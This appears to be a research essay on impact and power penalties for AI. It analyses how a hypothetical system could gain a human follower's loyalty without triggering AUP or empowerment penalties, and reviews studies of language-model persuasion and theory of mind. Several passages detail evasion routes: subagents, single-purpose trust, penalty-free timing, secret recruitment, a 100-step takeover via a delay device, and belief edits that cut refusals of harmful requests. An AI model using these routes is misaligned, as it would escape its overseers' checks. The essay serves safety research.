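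These results show that a robot can take account of a person's beliefs in planning, but Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand and calculated the relevant values from them. The workshop version of the paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), suggests that the robot could generate the policies itself by sampling reward functions the human might have and learning in simulation how someone with each one would behave. To do this, the robot must know what the human can observe and have actions available that are equivalent to the human's.

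Klassen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not represent beliefs explicitly. Beliefs enter only through the value functions, which depend on how the human would act after seeing certain things. The method therefore has difficulty with tasks whose goal is to learn something, and it cannot penalize a false belief that does the human no harm. They list modeling beliefs explicitly as an open challenge. Another is building psychologically realistic models of how beliefs change, and they suggest that researchers might one day query language models for this. Classical logics of belief fit people poorly because they assume that everyone believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

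The method bases its penalty on how well the human does, not on how much power the robot has. An officer who is happy to help the system might lose nothing by it. The human also acts only after the robot has finished, so they cannot do the robot a favor. A power penalty could still borrow the idea of predicting what people do from what they themselves have seen. If the officer's predicted behavior depends on whether they have had the conversation, the system's attainable utilities will depend on it too.

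### Why loyalty is harder to model than a belief about a fact

In the first three kitchen experiments, the human's belief about the dishes has two possible values, one for each cupboard. The robot can use what the human has seen to tell which value is likely. The human's next action then follows from this belief and from goals that the robot's actions don't change.

Loyalty is a disposition to comply with many possible requests, most of which the system will never make. If there are ten kinds of request and an officer would either grant or refuse each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of loyalty, even ignoring degrees of willingness.

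A model with a single loyalty variable usually reduces a person's pattern of compliance to one number. For example, an officer might do as asked 90% of the time about files but ignore every request about visitors, so that the officer's actions match those requests only 50% of the time. If the system makes both kinds of request equally often, average compliance is 70%. A model that applies this average to everything calculates a gain in attainable utility of 0.2 for each goal about files or visitors, when the true gains are 0.4 for files and zero for visitors. If all the auxiliary goals concern files, the penalty for winning over this officer is half of what it should be.

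Jha and colleagues mention that beliefs could also be seen as dispositions, a view they trace to the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle. They say that if this view is right, predicting someone's internal decision-making states and how these change is functionally equivalent to inferring their beliefs. Even on this view, loyalty differs in practice from a belief about a fact. When someone learns where the dishes are, their existing desires determine most of what they will do with the information. Loyalty can change the desires themselves, so the old ones no longer predict what the person will do.

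Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework lets another agent's beliefs change in response to what that agent observes, but keeps its reward function fixed. The framework can therefore represent an officer who learns that the system gives good advice, but not one who comes to share the system's goals. It also rules out actions that directly alter another agent's beliefs or preferences. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare such actions to "mind control" and consider them incompatible with autonomy.

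A designer could partly get around this by giving the modeled officer a fixed desire to help anyone who gives good advice. The officer would then become loyal by coming to believe that the system gives good advice. This works for loyalty based on trust, but it would wrongly predict that a devoted follower stops helping as soon as the advice turns out to be bad.

### People who adapt to being influenced

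A model can also go wrong by assuming that a person's response will never change. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) studied how long a robot's influence lasts. In one study, participants shared a simulated road with an autonomous car that tried to slow them down, for instance by merging in front of them. The car assumed that drivers always respond to the same move in the same way. Forty-five people took part online and 10 drove in person, and each encountered the car 36 times. By the end, the online participants chose to pass the car more often, and the in-person drivers got further along the road.

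Sagheb and colleagues propose a model with two hidden variables. The first is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The second is the set of rules by which the person changes strategy in response to the robot. These rules can also change. For example, a driver who at first yields to a merging car may learn to speed up instead.

Twenty participants encountered a car that used this model, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. Exact planning with the two hidden variables quickly becomes impractical, so the car used an approximation. It slowed participants down more than a car with a fixed human model did, and more than a car that added random noise to its actions. The sessions were short and involved giving way in traffic, so they provide no direct evidence about how loyalty lasts.

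A power penalty can overstate the value of a follower if its model treats loyalty as permanent. Suppose that a request raises the chance of the requested outcome by 0.4 if the officer is loyal and by nothing otherwise, and that each request has a 20% chance of ending the officer's loyalty. After five requests, the officer is still loyal with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the sixth request raises the chance of the outcome by only 0.13. The model still predicts a gain of 0.4.

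A fixed model also misses actions that help influence *last*. In another experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, 11 participants repeatedly crossed paths with a drone whose goal was to get them to let it go first. The drone chose its actions partly to keep them uncertain about its goals, which in practice meant switching at random between pushing ahead and giving way early. Over 25 encounters, it had to back away from people less than a drone with a fixed human model did. A world model that leaves out people's beliefs about the system's goals will not predict this benefit of being unpredictable, so the penalty will not count it.

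### Followers who recruit others

Beliefs about other people's motives also matter when one follower recruits another. Suppose the loyal officer has a colleague who makes the same kind of choice, X or Y, in a second archive. The system can send the colleague requests, but only the officer can win the colleague over. The colleague becomes loyal 80% of the time if the officer's praise for the system seems sincere, but 20% of the time if the colleague suspects that the system is behind the praise.

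A model can include recruitment without representing any of this by using an average rate of, say, 50%. Winning over the officer then also raises the attainable utility of each outcome in the second archive by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose the system has one chance to ask the officer to keep their conversations secret. With the rate fixed at 50%, secrecy makes no difference in the model, so the request gets no penalty. But if secrecy removes a suspicion the colleague would otherwise have had, the real chance of recruitment rises from 20% to 80%, and the attainable utility of each outcome in the second archive rises by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

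A history-based model could capture this if it had data on both open and secret recruitment. Without such data, the system needs a model of what the colleague believes about the officer. The reputation model of Rens and colleagues takes third parties' opinions into account, but it would not be enough because its agents learn about reputations only by observing actions. A follower in that model cannot recommend the system to someone.

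Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDPs formalize nested beliefs. An agent in an ordinary POMDP has beliefs about the physical state of the world, but in an interactive POMDP its beliefs are about pairs (s, m), where s is a physical state and m is a model of the other agent. That model can include the other agent's own beliefs, which may be about the first agent's beliefs, and so on without end.

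Planning with unlimited nesting can only be approximated, though ever more closely, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also define versions with a fixed number of levels. At level 0, an agent treats everyone else as noise, as in an ordinary POMDP. At level 1, it has beliefs about level-0 agents, and each further level adds beliefs about the levels below.

In the recruitment example, the colleague judges the officer's motives (level 1), the officer anticipates that judgment (level 2), and the system anticipates the officer (level 3). If the planner considers M possible models at each level, solving a problem with l levels is equivalent to solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about 1,000 POMDPs.

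Each of these is difficult on its own. For a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. For an infinite horizon, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) presents the first generally applicable methods for finding approximately optimal plans with finite nesting. These methods still limit the depth of nesting, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that an agent with a fixed number of levels may fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply, such as a colleague who expects the officer to hide the connection.

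The number of people is also an obstacle, because the memory and computation required grow exponentially with the number of agents, according to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015). An earlier method found good plans for one agent interacting with four others when the problem had no special structure to exploit. A department of 100 people who may each be loyal or neutral has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of attitudes.

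The 2015 paper reduces the computation by using anonymity, which means that only the number of agents taking each action matters, not which agents they are. A model of the department could then track just how many of the 100 people are loyal, a number with only 101 possible values. But this would work for a power penalty only if all 100 people could do the same things for the system. If one of them controls the only key to the archive, the model has to track that person's loyalty separately.

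## Loyalties that a correct model still undercounts

An AI with a perfect model of people would know how the records officer will respond to anything it says. A penalty based on that model can still miss a new loyalty, because attainable utility and empowerment both depend on what the AI itself could later do. Attainable utility also depends on which goals the designer listed. A follower can be very useful to the AI but give it no new options, or only one that doesn't affect how well it could achieve any of the listed goals.

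### Trust that serves one plan

Michael Cohen raised this problem in the comments under *Towards a New Impact Measure*. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, takes a different approach to limiting an AI's ambitions, presenting an algorithm for a general AI that does not seek arbitrary power.

Suppose an AI wants a human operator to run a certain program. Cohen accepted that AUP discourages the obvious plan, which is to win the operator over first and then hand over the program. Between those two steps, the operator would run anything, so the AI could achieve almost any goal, and AUP penalizes reaching that position. But the AI could instead hand over the program first and then argue only for running that program. The operator's trust would be no use for anything else, so the attainable utilities of other goals would stay about the same.

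The order matters because AUP compares attainable utilities after each action. If a single action covered the whole exchange, general trust could arise and disappear within it without affecting the penalty. Turner thought real-world actions are probably fine-grained enough to prevent this.

Turner also asked why the operator's trust wouldn't help with other goals. Cohen replied that the AI has already committed itself to one use of that trust. He claimed only that such a strategy exists, not that trust usually works this way. Its existence is enough to be a problem, because an AI under this penalty has a reason to look for arguments that persuade the operator to accept one program without making the operator easier to persuade about the next.

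Turner's best reply was that a program that takes over the world would also make the AI's existence more secure, which helps with any goal. For a small-scale equivalent in the archive, suppose X is renewing the system's access to its servers, and a neutral officer does this half the time. An officer who does it 90% of the time makes attainable utility 1.8 times as high for every goal that requires the system to be running. AUP would therefore detect this officer's loyalty with almost any set of auxiliary goals, even though the loyalty has only one purpose.

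Cohen answered that the program could be a new agent, designed to hold down the first AI's prospects for other goals just enough to cancel the gain. A human supporter could have the same effect without anyone designing it. Suppose the officer believes in the system's indexing project and renews its access 90% of the time while it works on the index. If the system switched to anything else, the officer would go back to renewing half the time. The attainable utility of an auxiliary goal is calculated as if the system dropped its task to pursue that goal, which would lose it the officer's support. The penalty is therefore zero, although the system's prospects for its actual task have risen by 80%.

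Turner's other defense was a check he called intent verification. It adds a prohibitive penalty to any action that doesn't make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. The check should catch steps whose only use is to lower the AUP penalty, but it would not catch persuading this officer, because that does advance the main goal. Cohen also pointed out that if intent verification were enough to make an AI safe, we would learn little about AUP from the safety of the two combined. Turner answered that he had not yet claimed AUP was safe for very advanced AI.

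*Towards a New Impact Measure* includes a theorem that an AI can't change its ability to achieve its main goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other goal. This doesn't settle the matter in Turner's favor, because that other goal may have very little weight in the penalty or be missing from the designer's list. Another commenter noted that a goal that simply rewards having taken the action in question would satisfy the theorem.

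### An officer devoted to one outcome

If the conversation makes the officer pick X 90% of the time, whatever the system asks for, the officer's choice gives no information about the request, so the system's empowerment is 0 bits.

The system had more empowerment before the conversation. By choosing whether to have the conversation, it could set the chance of X at 0.9 or 0.5, which gave it 0.15 bits of empowerment. If it could have won the officer over to either X or Y, it would have had 0.53 bits, the same as with an obedient officer. Creating a devoted follower uses up this empowerment, so a penalty on empowerment would have to apply earlier, when the system gains the ability to persuade.

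AUP does better if the designer has listed the right auxiliary goals. The attainable utility of X rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and that of Y falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If both are listed, the penalty is 0.4 for each, or 0.8 in total, the same as for an obedient officer. If neither is listed, and no other auxiliary goal depends on the officer's choice, the penalty is zero.

A long list of goals can dilute the penalty even when it includes X. Suppose the designer lists 100 goals, each about a different decision in the archive and each with an attainable utility of 0.5. The scale is then 50. An officer who makes all 100 decisions and does as asked 90% of the time raises every attainable utility by 0.4, so the scaled penalty is 40/50 = 0.8. An officer who is devoted to one listed outcome and neutral about the rest raises only one of them, so the scaled penalty is 0.4/50 = 0.008.

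Turner argued for choosing goals at random because attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. Single-purpose loyalty is an exception, and an AI trying to reduce its penalty has an incentive to find such exceptions.

### Followers who act without orders

A follower who needs no instructions raises a different problem. In the series of posts *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong considers an AI that builds another agent (a subagent) to do its work.

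In the main example, a robot is on a grid with two buttons. Its task is to get the blue button pressed, and the only auxiliary goal is to get the red button pressed. A press by any robot counts. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, so with a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable utility for that button is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. For simplicity, Armstrong first uses the inaction baseline and penalizes only increases.

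The robot must therefore stay at least eight squares from the red button to avoid a penalty. The direct route to the blue button passes closer than that, so the robot has to take a winding corridor, which takes 28 moves and gives a reward of 0.9²⁸ = 0.05. A subagent could take the direct route in nine moves, for a reward of 0.39 before counting the time needed to build it. Building the subagent increases the reward if it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

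When the subagent is one move from the red button, the robot's own attainable utility is still 0.43, because the formula covers only what the robot itself could do. But if the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the robot could have the button pressed in one move, and its attainable utility would be 0.9. To escape the penalty, the robot has to give up some control over the subagent. Naiff and Goel write that, in general, subagents can get around a penalty on gaining abilities but not a penalty on losing them.

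Under the inaction baseline, the subagent's one remaining limit is that it can't be on its way to press the red button. If it were, the robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, so the robot's attainable utility would rise. The subagent can still have the power to press the button, as long as it isn't going to use that power.

The stepwise baseline can remove even this limit. It never penalizes doing nothing, so once the subagent is running, the robot can stand still while the subagent does anything. The robot only has to avoid a penalty during construction, and Armstrong's solution is to program the subagent to wait two turns before acting freely. Switching the subagent on then brings no penalty, because the robot's quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself.

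AUP can miss a human follower even without a special program. Suppose X and Y are equally likely to be the option that helps the system's task, and the officer will find out which one it is before deciding. The conversation leads the officer to share the system's aims, so the officer picks the helpful option 90% of the time but takes no requests. This raises the system's chance of getting the help it needs from 0.5 to 0.9. But at the time of the conversation, the chance that the officer will pick X is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as with a neutral officer, and the system can't change it. The same is true of Y, so both attainable utilities stay at 0.5.

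| What the officer does 90% of the time | Gain for the main task | AUP penalty, with X and Y as the auxiliary goals | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does as asked | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Picks X, which helps the task | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Picks whichever option helps the task | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty in the last row is zero only if the officer has independent sources of information about which option helps. If the officer relies on the system for this, the system can get X by claiming that X helps, and the penalty returns to 0.8.

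The penalty also depends on the baseline. Once it becomes clear that X is the helpful option, X has a 90% chance in reality and a 50% chance in a world where the system never acted. The inaction baseline then gives a penalty of 0.8, while the stepwise baseline gives none because by then the officer will help even if the system does nothing.

### From built machines to persuaded people

Some of Armstrong's loopholes require the subagent to behave more precisely than persuasion could ensure. The subagent may have to keep the robot's attainable utility constant for every auxiliary goal and recognize when the robot starts pursuing one of them. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* advises programming the subagent as early as possible and making the program hard to change, since the robot could gain power from being able to reprogram it.

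Nobody can fix a person's behavior in this way. Someone the system has won over will probably keep listening to it, and even slight deference adds to the penalty. Suppose the officer who shares the system's aims does as asked 20% of the time and otherwise picks whichever option seems helpful. The attainable utilities of X and Y are then each 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The penalty is 0.2, a quarter of the penalty for the obedient officer.

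The system could avoid this penalty by limiting its own later actions, which Armstrong considers the general problem behind subagents. Suppose it can choose when to talk to the officer. It could wait, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes, and talk to the officer just before losing contact. It would then be unable to make requests, so the penalty would be zero. Its chance of getting the help it needs would be 0.90, compared with 0.92 if it could still ask.

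Recruiting people is also easier than building robots in one respect, because the system doesn't have to give up any of its own abilities. In another of Armstrong's grids, the robot has to give its legs to the subagent. The robot's attainable utility for a red button 15 moves away then falls from 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21 to zero, and AUP penalizes losses as well as gains. An officer already has legs, keys and a job, so the system avoids this penalty.

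Armstrong would like to add the subagent's power to the robot's, but doubts that anyone can define it. A subagent could be as simple as a boulder rolling towards the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could do if it chose to turn south. People are much easier to identify as agents, but the designer would still have to separate the power an officer would use for the system from the power the officer has anyway.

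### Comparing futures in which the system stays idle

Krakovna replied that AUP can detect subagents if it uses idle projections, as with the vase on the conveyor belt. Anything the subagent does will then appear as a difference between the two projected futures, without anyone having to identify the subagent. In effect, building a subagent switches the robot to the inaction baseline for the rest of the episode.

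Krakovna acknowledged that this switch can benefit the robot. On a winding road, for example, the stepwise baseline with idle projections may penalize a car for every turn of the wheel, because the car would crash if it did nothing. The inaction baseline doesn't penalize these turns, so the car has a reason to let a subagent drive.

Armstrong objected that a subagent could behave well for as long as the robot did what the projection assumed, and do as it pleased once the robot did anything else. This strategy fails if the projection assumes that the robot stays idle and the robot actually does, because the subagent can't tell the projection from reality. The subagent then faces only the weaker limits of the inaction baseline.

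An idle projection that continues past the records officer's decision leaves out the favor an obedient officer would do, because the system never asks for it. But an officer devoted to X would act without being asked, so the same projection correctly shows that the chance of X has risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

The penalty can still miss an officer who picks whichever option helps the AI. The 2018 version of AUP averages each future over everything the system might observe, then compares the averages. The average chance of X is 0.5 in both futures, so the difference is zero. Comparing the two futures separately for each possible circumstance and then averaging the differences would give a penalty of 0.8.

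### Penalizing the main goal

A simpler way to count this officer's help is to use the AI's main goal as an auxiliary goal. *Towards a New Impact Measure* mentioned using it as the only auxiliary goal, and Turner developed the idea in 2020. An AI normally seeks power to become better able to achieve its own goal, so Turner proposed directly penalizing increases in that ability.

This version of AUP detects all three kinds of loyalty in the table, since each raises the attainable utility of the main task by 0.4. Dividing that by 0.5, the value of doing nothing, and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.54. This exceeds the 0.4 in expected reward from the officer's help, so the system would not try to win the officer over. It would if λ were below 0.5.

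The system could still avoid the penalty through timing. In a comment under *Towards a New Impact Measure*, one reader imagined an AI that can seize control in 100 steps. It first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it pauses along the way. Pausing also takes one step, so the AI loses a step whether or not it pauses. Each action on the way to seizing control therefore leaves the AI no better off than doing nothing at that point would, and the penalty is zero.

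Persuasion often has this kind of slack without any device. Suppose the system needs ten daily conversations to win over an officer who will make a decision in 30 days. Missing one day doesn't change the result, so the penalty for each conversation is zero, which is the off-switch problem spread over several steps.

Turner's refined formula divides the gain from an action by what the system would lose by doing nothing for one step. If it would lose nothing, the system does nothing. In the archive, the system would therefore wait until ten days were left, when missing one conversation would mean losing the officer. Each of the ten conversations would then receive the full penalty of λ, for a total of 6.7 if λ is 0.67. The officer's help is worth 0.4, so the system would not start the conversations.

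But almost any ten-step job with a tight deadline would receive a similar penalty, including the indexing that the designer wants done. Critics of the proposal worried that the penalty directly opposes the task, so the system would either do nothing or pursue its goal without restraint, depending on λ. Turner agreed there were good arguments that the equations didn't work as well as hoped. The equations also can't distinguish a devoted officer from a faster scanner if both improve the system's prospects for its task by the same amount.

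## What present AI systems represent about other people's minds

To predict how a real records officer will behave, a language model has to rely on what it learned in training and from the conversation. Researchers can study what the model represents about people by testing its behavior or by examining its *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text.

Many behavioral tests use short stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. The test is to predict where she will look for it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them gives the right answer, with no need to attribute any belief to Sally.

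They instead tested planning theory of mind, the use of a causal model of someone's mental states to choose actions that will change those states. They contrast this with *associative* theory of mind, which consists of learned links between cues to someone's mental state and that person's behavior.

### A persuasion game with a rational target

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, for example on AI development. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three things, such as safety, development speed and public trust, which makes nine facts. The target may like, dislike or be indifferent to each of these things. The persuader knows all nine facts, but the target doesn't know four of them.

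Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target prefers C at first but would prefer B if it knew everything. It will choose A only if it learns two of the four missing facts and neither of the other two, so the persuader can't win by telling it everything or nothing.

A persuader who disclosed n facts at random, with repeats allowed, would win with probability

P(n) = (7/9)ⁿ [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

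The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracketed term is the chance of including both helpful facts, given that neither harmful one is included. The result is highest, at 7.5%, when n = 6.

The game has two conditions. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader has to find this out through conversation.

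The target in the first experiment was a program that always chose the best proposal given its preferences and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully and treated every fact it received as true, but it volunteered no information and ignored all other arguments. Moore and colleagues ran about 200 games per condition with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and compared them with about 200 games per condition played by 124 people.

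In the hidden condition, o3 won 6% of its games, no better than chance, while people won 29%. In the revealed condition, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, an earlier paper on the same game, found a similar reversal with o1, the model before o3.

In the hidden condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game about what the target knew or liked, and disclosed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, although each extra fact could be harmful. In one game, o3 began by praising its proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust, and learned only several messages later that the target disliked both. It then argued that some effects were much larger than others, which doesn't affect how the program chooses.

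### The same game with people as targets

In the second experiment, which had 152 participants including the human persuaders, people replaced the program as targets. Moore and colleagues told these targets what to like or dislike and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those standards. In the third experiment, which had 79 participants, targets used their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

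The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 29% (202) | 6% (about 200) |
| Rational program | Revealed | 22% (199) | 65% (about 200) |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 34% (44) | 51% (43) |
| Person with assigned preferences | Revealed | 35% (62) | 66% (35) |
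| Person with their own preferences | Hidden | 37% (57) | 43% (23) |
| Person with their own preferences | Revealed | 54% (48) | 94% (18) |

Against people, o3 did far better than chance even in the hidden condition, but its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. The last row for o3 is based on only 18 games, because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the target's own preferences. This rule removed 78% of o3's games in this condition, but o3's lead over human persuaders was still significant when the researchers relaxed it.

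o3 did this while asking people very little. In the hidden condition, it averaged 0.4 questions per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. People often volunteer what they think, which makes questions less necessary, and they also respond to arguments that the program would ignore. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried to change what the target valued, by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

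Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people effectively without planning theory of mind. Human persuaders also seemed to use it rarely in the second and third experiments.

### Influence that a system's own model may not record

A system might win people over without modeling their minds. A power penalty calculated from the system's own world model would then miss the influence the system had gained. The experiments make this plausible but don't establish it.

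Moore and colleagues separate finding out a target's mental state from working out which facts will change its choice. o3 was weak at finding out, but when it could see what the target knew and liked, it used this information better than people did. Its failure to discover a mental state therefore doesn't show that it can't represent one. Moore and colleagues say that their results do not identify the mechanism. o3 may have had trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what the program knew, or it may be unused to a conversation partner that volunteers nothing. It might represent a talkative officer's views quite well.

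A power penalty does not require theory of mind. If a system had learned only that long, fact-filled messages win over about half of the people who read them, AUP would still count that 50% chance of success. The experiments recorded the targets' choices but not o3's predictions of those choices, so they can't be used to judge whether its forecasts would have been accurate.

A forecast would miss the influence if it came from a model that treats people as more rational than they are. The program in the first experiment is such a model because it has fixed preferences and responds only to facts. Moore and colleagues calculated what it would have chosen given the facts disclosed in the games with people. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3's messages would have persuaded the program in 2% of games, but they persuaded people in 51%.

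None of the targets in these games wanted the persuader's proposal at the start. If "the target chooses A" were an auxiliary goal, a penalty based on the rational model would count a gain of about 0.02 from o3's messages, when the real gain was 0.51. In the third experiment, with both conditions combined, it would count a gain of 0.12, when the real gain was 0.66.

Some of this difference comes from how the program handled ties rather than from rhetoric. When two proposals were equally good for the program, it kept whichever one it had preferred first, while people were free to switch. People in the second experiment made the same choice as the program in 61% of games and an equally good one in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them than the program's would have been. A model that let people side with the persuader when they lost nothing by it would therefore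 reproduce some of the missing influence.

The game also ends after a single choice, so it doesn't measure whether the targets would have been more willing to go along with o3's later requests, which stored influence requires.

### Producing beliefs through actions

A system can also change what people believe by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can plan this. The model receives a goal such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects, put them in containers and change their properties. One solution is to put Liam and Ava in the break room, send Liam out, and then move Ava elsewhere.

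Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making one person wrongly think that another knows where an object is. Slater and colleagues combined up to three basic goals in one task. They set each of 120 goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks.

Six models attempted all 600 tasks, and forty people who had passed two easy screening tasks did 15 tasks each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only model to do better than people. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 completed 350, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 209, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed one between them. All the models, like the people, did better when every belief in the goal was true.

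GPT-5's task was quite different from the hidden condition in which o3 failed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Slater and colleagues' characters have no hidden preferences, and the model controls everything they see, so it has nothing to find out by asking. The task is closer to the revealed condition, in which o3 also did well.

The characters also go wherever the model sends them, so the tasks don't test whether the model can predict obedience, which a power penalty would require. Slater and colleagues acknowledge both this limitation and that they tested only beliefs, not desires or intentions. They add that the models may have used shortcuts, since the better models' performance varied more with the setting than people's did.

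They also gave the models a question-and-answer version of each task, in which a model read a story where the goal came true and had to say what each character believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly for 355 of the 440 false-belief tasks, many more than it could complete by acting. Models usually show this gap between answering questions and acting on the same knowledge.

GPT-5, by contrast, completed 74 false-belief tasks despite getting at least one of their questions wrong. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks whose questions it had failed and 82% of those whose questions it had passed, so its answers were a poor guide to what it could do. If a designer asked a system questions to find out what it knew about people, and based the penalty on its answers, the penalty could miss beliefs that the system was able to produce.

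### From an attitude to what someone does next

To count loyalty, a model has to recognize that someone trusts the system and predict what that person will do as a result. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps on real conversations between people, taken from counseling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity.

In the first step, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. Most of the 14 models answered at least 80% of these questions correctly. Questions about trust tended to be harder than the rest. GPT-5, for example, scored 84% on trust and at least 95% on each of the other five.

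For the second step, Yadav and colleagues gave each model only a description of the mental states, without the conversation, and asked it to choose which of four continuations followed from them. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-5 scored between 15% and 17%, depending on the kind of conversation, and most of the other models also scored near or below chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 80% and 87%. A professional counselor answered a sample of 20 of these questions, all correctly.

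Much of the difficulty came from the wrong answers, which GPT-4o had written to resemble the right one. A score below chance suggests that they drew models away from the right answer. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score on the counseling questions rose from 15% to 95%. Most models could therefore connect a mental state to the general topic of what came next, but could not pick out the right response from similar ones. A penalty depends on this finer distinction, because a loyal officer and a neutral one might both reply politely to a request that only the loyal one will carry out.

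Gemini 3 Pro's result suggests that this weakness is not inherent to language models. When the smaller model Mistral 24B read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, with references to the answer options masked, its score on the counseling questions rose from 6% to 60%. But the models were judging trust between two other people, and nobody asked them how far someone trusted the models themselves.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, which uses a multiplayer word game, found that newer reasoning models were significantly worse than older models at theory-of-mind tasks adapted from psychology. On key measures of play, language models also did worse than both people and simple programs that compare word meanings.

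Developers have replaced all the models in these tests with more capable ones, so the scores don't show what the best systems of late 2026 can do. There appears to be no published theory-of-mind test of those systems. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested somewhat newer models than the other studies, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 as persuaders, but the targets were other AI models. Gemini 3.1 clearly influenced GPT-5.4 Mini in two of three settings but had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in any. These results measure the persuader's effect on its target but don't show how it represented that target.

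### Beliefs inside the network

Behavior alone doesn't show what a model represents, because different internal processes can produce the same answer. Researchers can look inside a model with a *probe*, a small classifier they train to predict something, such as what a character believes, from the model's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used probes on two models, each with about seven billion parameters, as they read false-belief stories. The probes could separately recover what the main character believed and what was true.

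A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this with stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model is asked what one character believes a container holds. If that character didn't see it being filled, the correct answer is "unknown".

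Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, and answers a question by finding the right drink's label and using it to look up the word. In one test, they used a story where the right answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and another where it was tea, the first drink mentioned. They copied activations from the tea story into the coffee story while the model was working out its answer.

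If the copied activations contained the word "tea", the model should have answered "tea". If they contained only the label "first drink", it should have looked up the first drink in the original story, which was beer. Activations copied from the middle layers of Llama-3-70B consistently produced the answer "beer", while those from the last layers produced "tea". The researchers also found a label for whether one character can see another, which the model uses to update the beliefs it attributes to the observer.

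*Mechanist* (2026) also found separate attention heads, the components that move information between words, for two kinds of belief state. Adjusting these heads improved the models' reasoning about beliefs and made at most 1.4% of previously correct answers wrong.

Some models, then, represent other people's simple beliefs about facts and use those representations. This kind of belief mattered in Klassen and colleagues' kitchen example, where the human had to know which cupboard held the dishes. A penalty covering only such beliefs could probably use what these models already compute.

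### What models represent about their users

The records officer would be a user of the system, not a character in a story. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what three models with seven or eight billion parameters infer about their users. After a conversation, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including education, income, intent and whether the user was skeptical or trusting of AI.

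They then trained two simple maps, A and B, while leaving the model itself unchanged:

v = A h

h′ = h + B v

Here h is the model's activations at one layer. The first map compresses the activations at the end of the conversation into v, a list of 128 numbers. The second map adds this information to the activations of a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts the maps until the second copy gives nearly the same answers about the user as the first.

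This lets researchers edit a belief about the user as well as read it. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing v from one value of an attribute towards another changed 78% of the model's answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for a random push of the same size. But the edits also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes.

Such beliefs affect what the model does. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but 62% of them after Holmov and colleagues shifted its view of the user's intent from hostile towards harmless.

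Trust in AI is the closest of the 13 attributes to loyalty, but it would make a poor attitude variable. The direction from "skeptical" to "trusting" was almost the same as the directions for good versus bad intent, tolerance of errors, and a friendly manner. Their average similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical. A penalty based on this direction could count evidence that an officer means well as a gain in influence over that officer.

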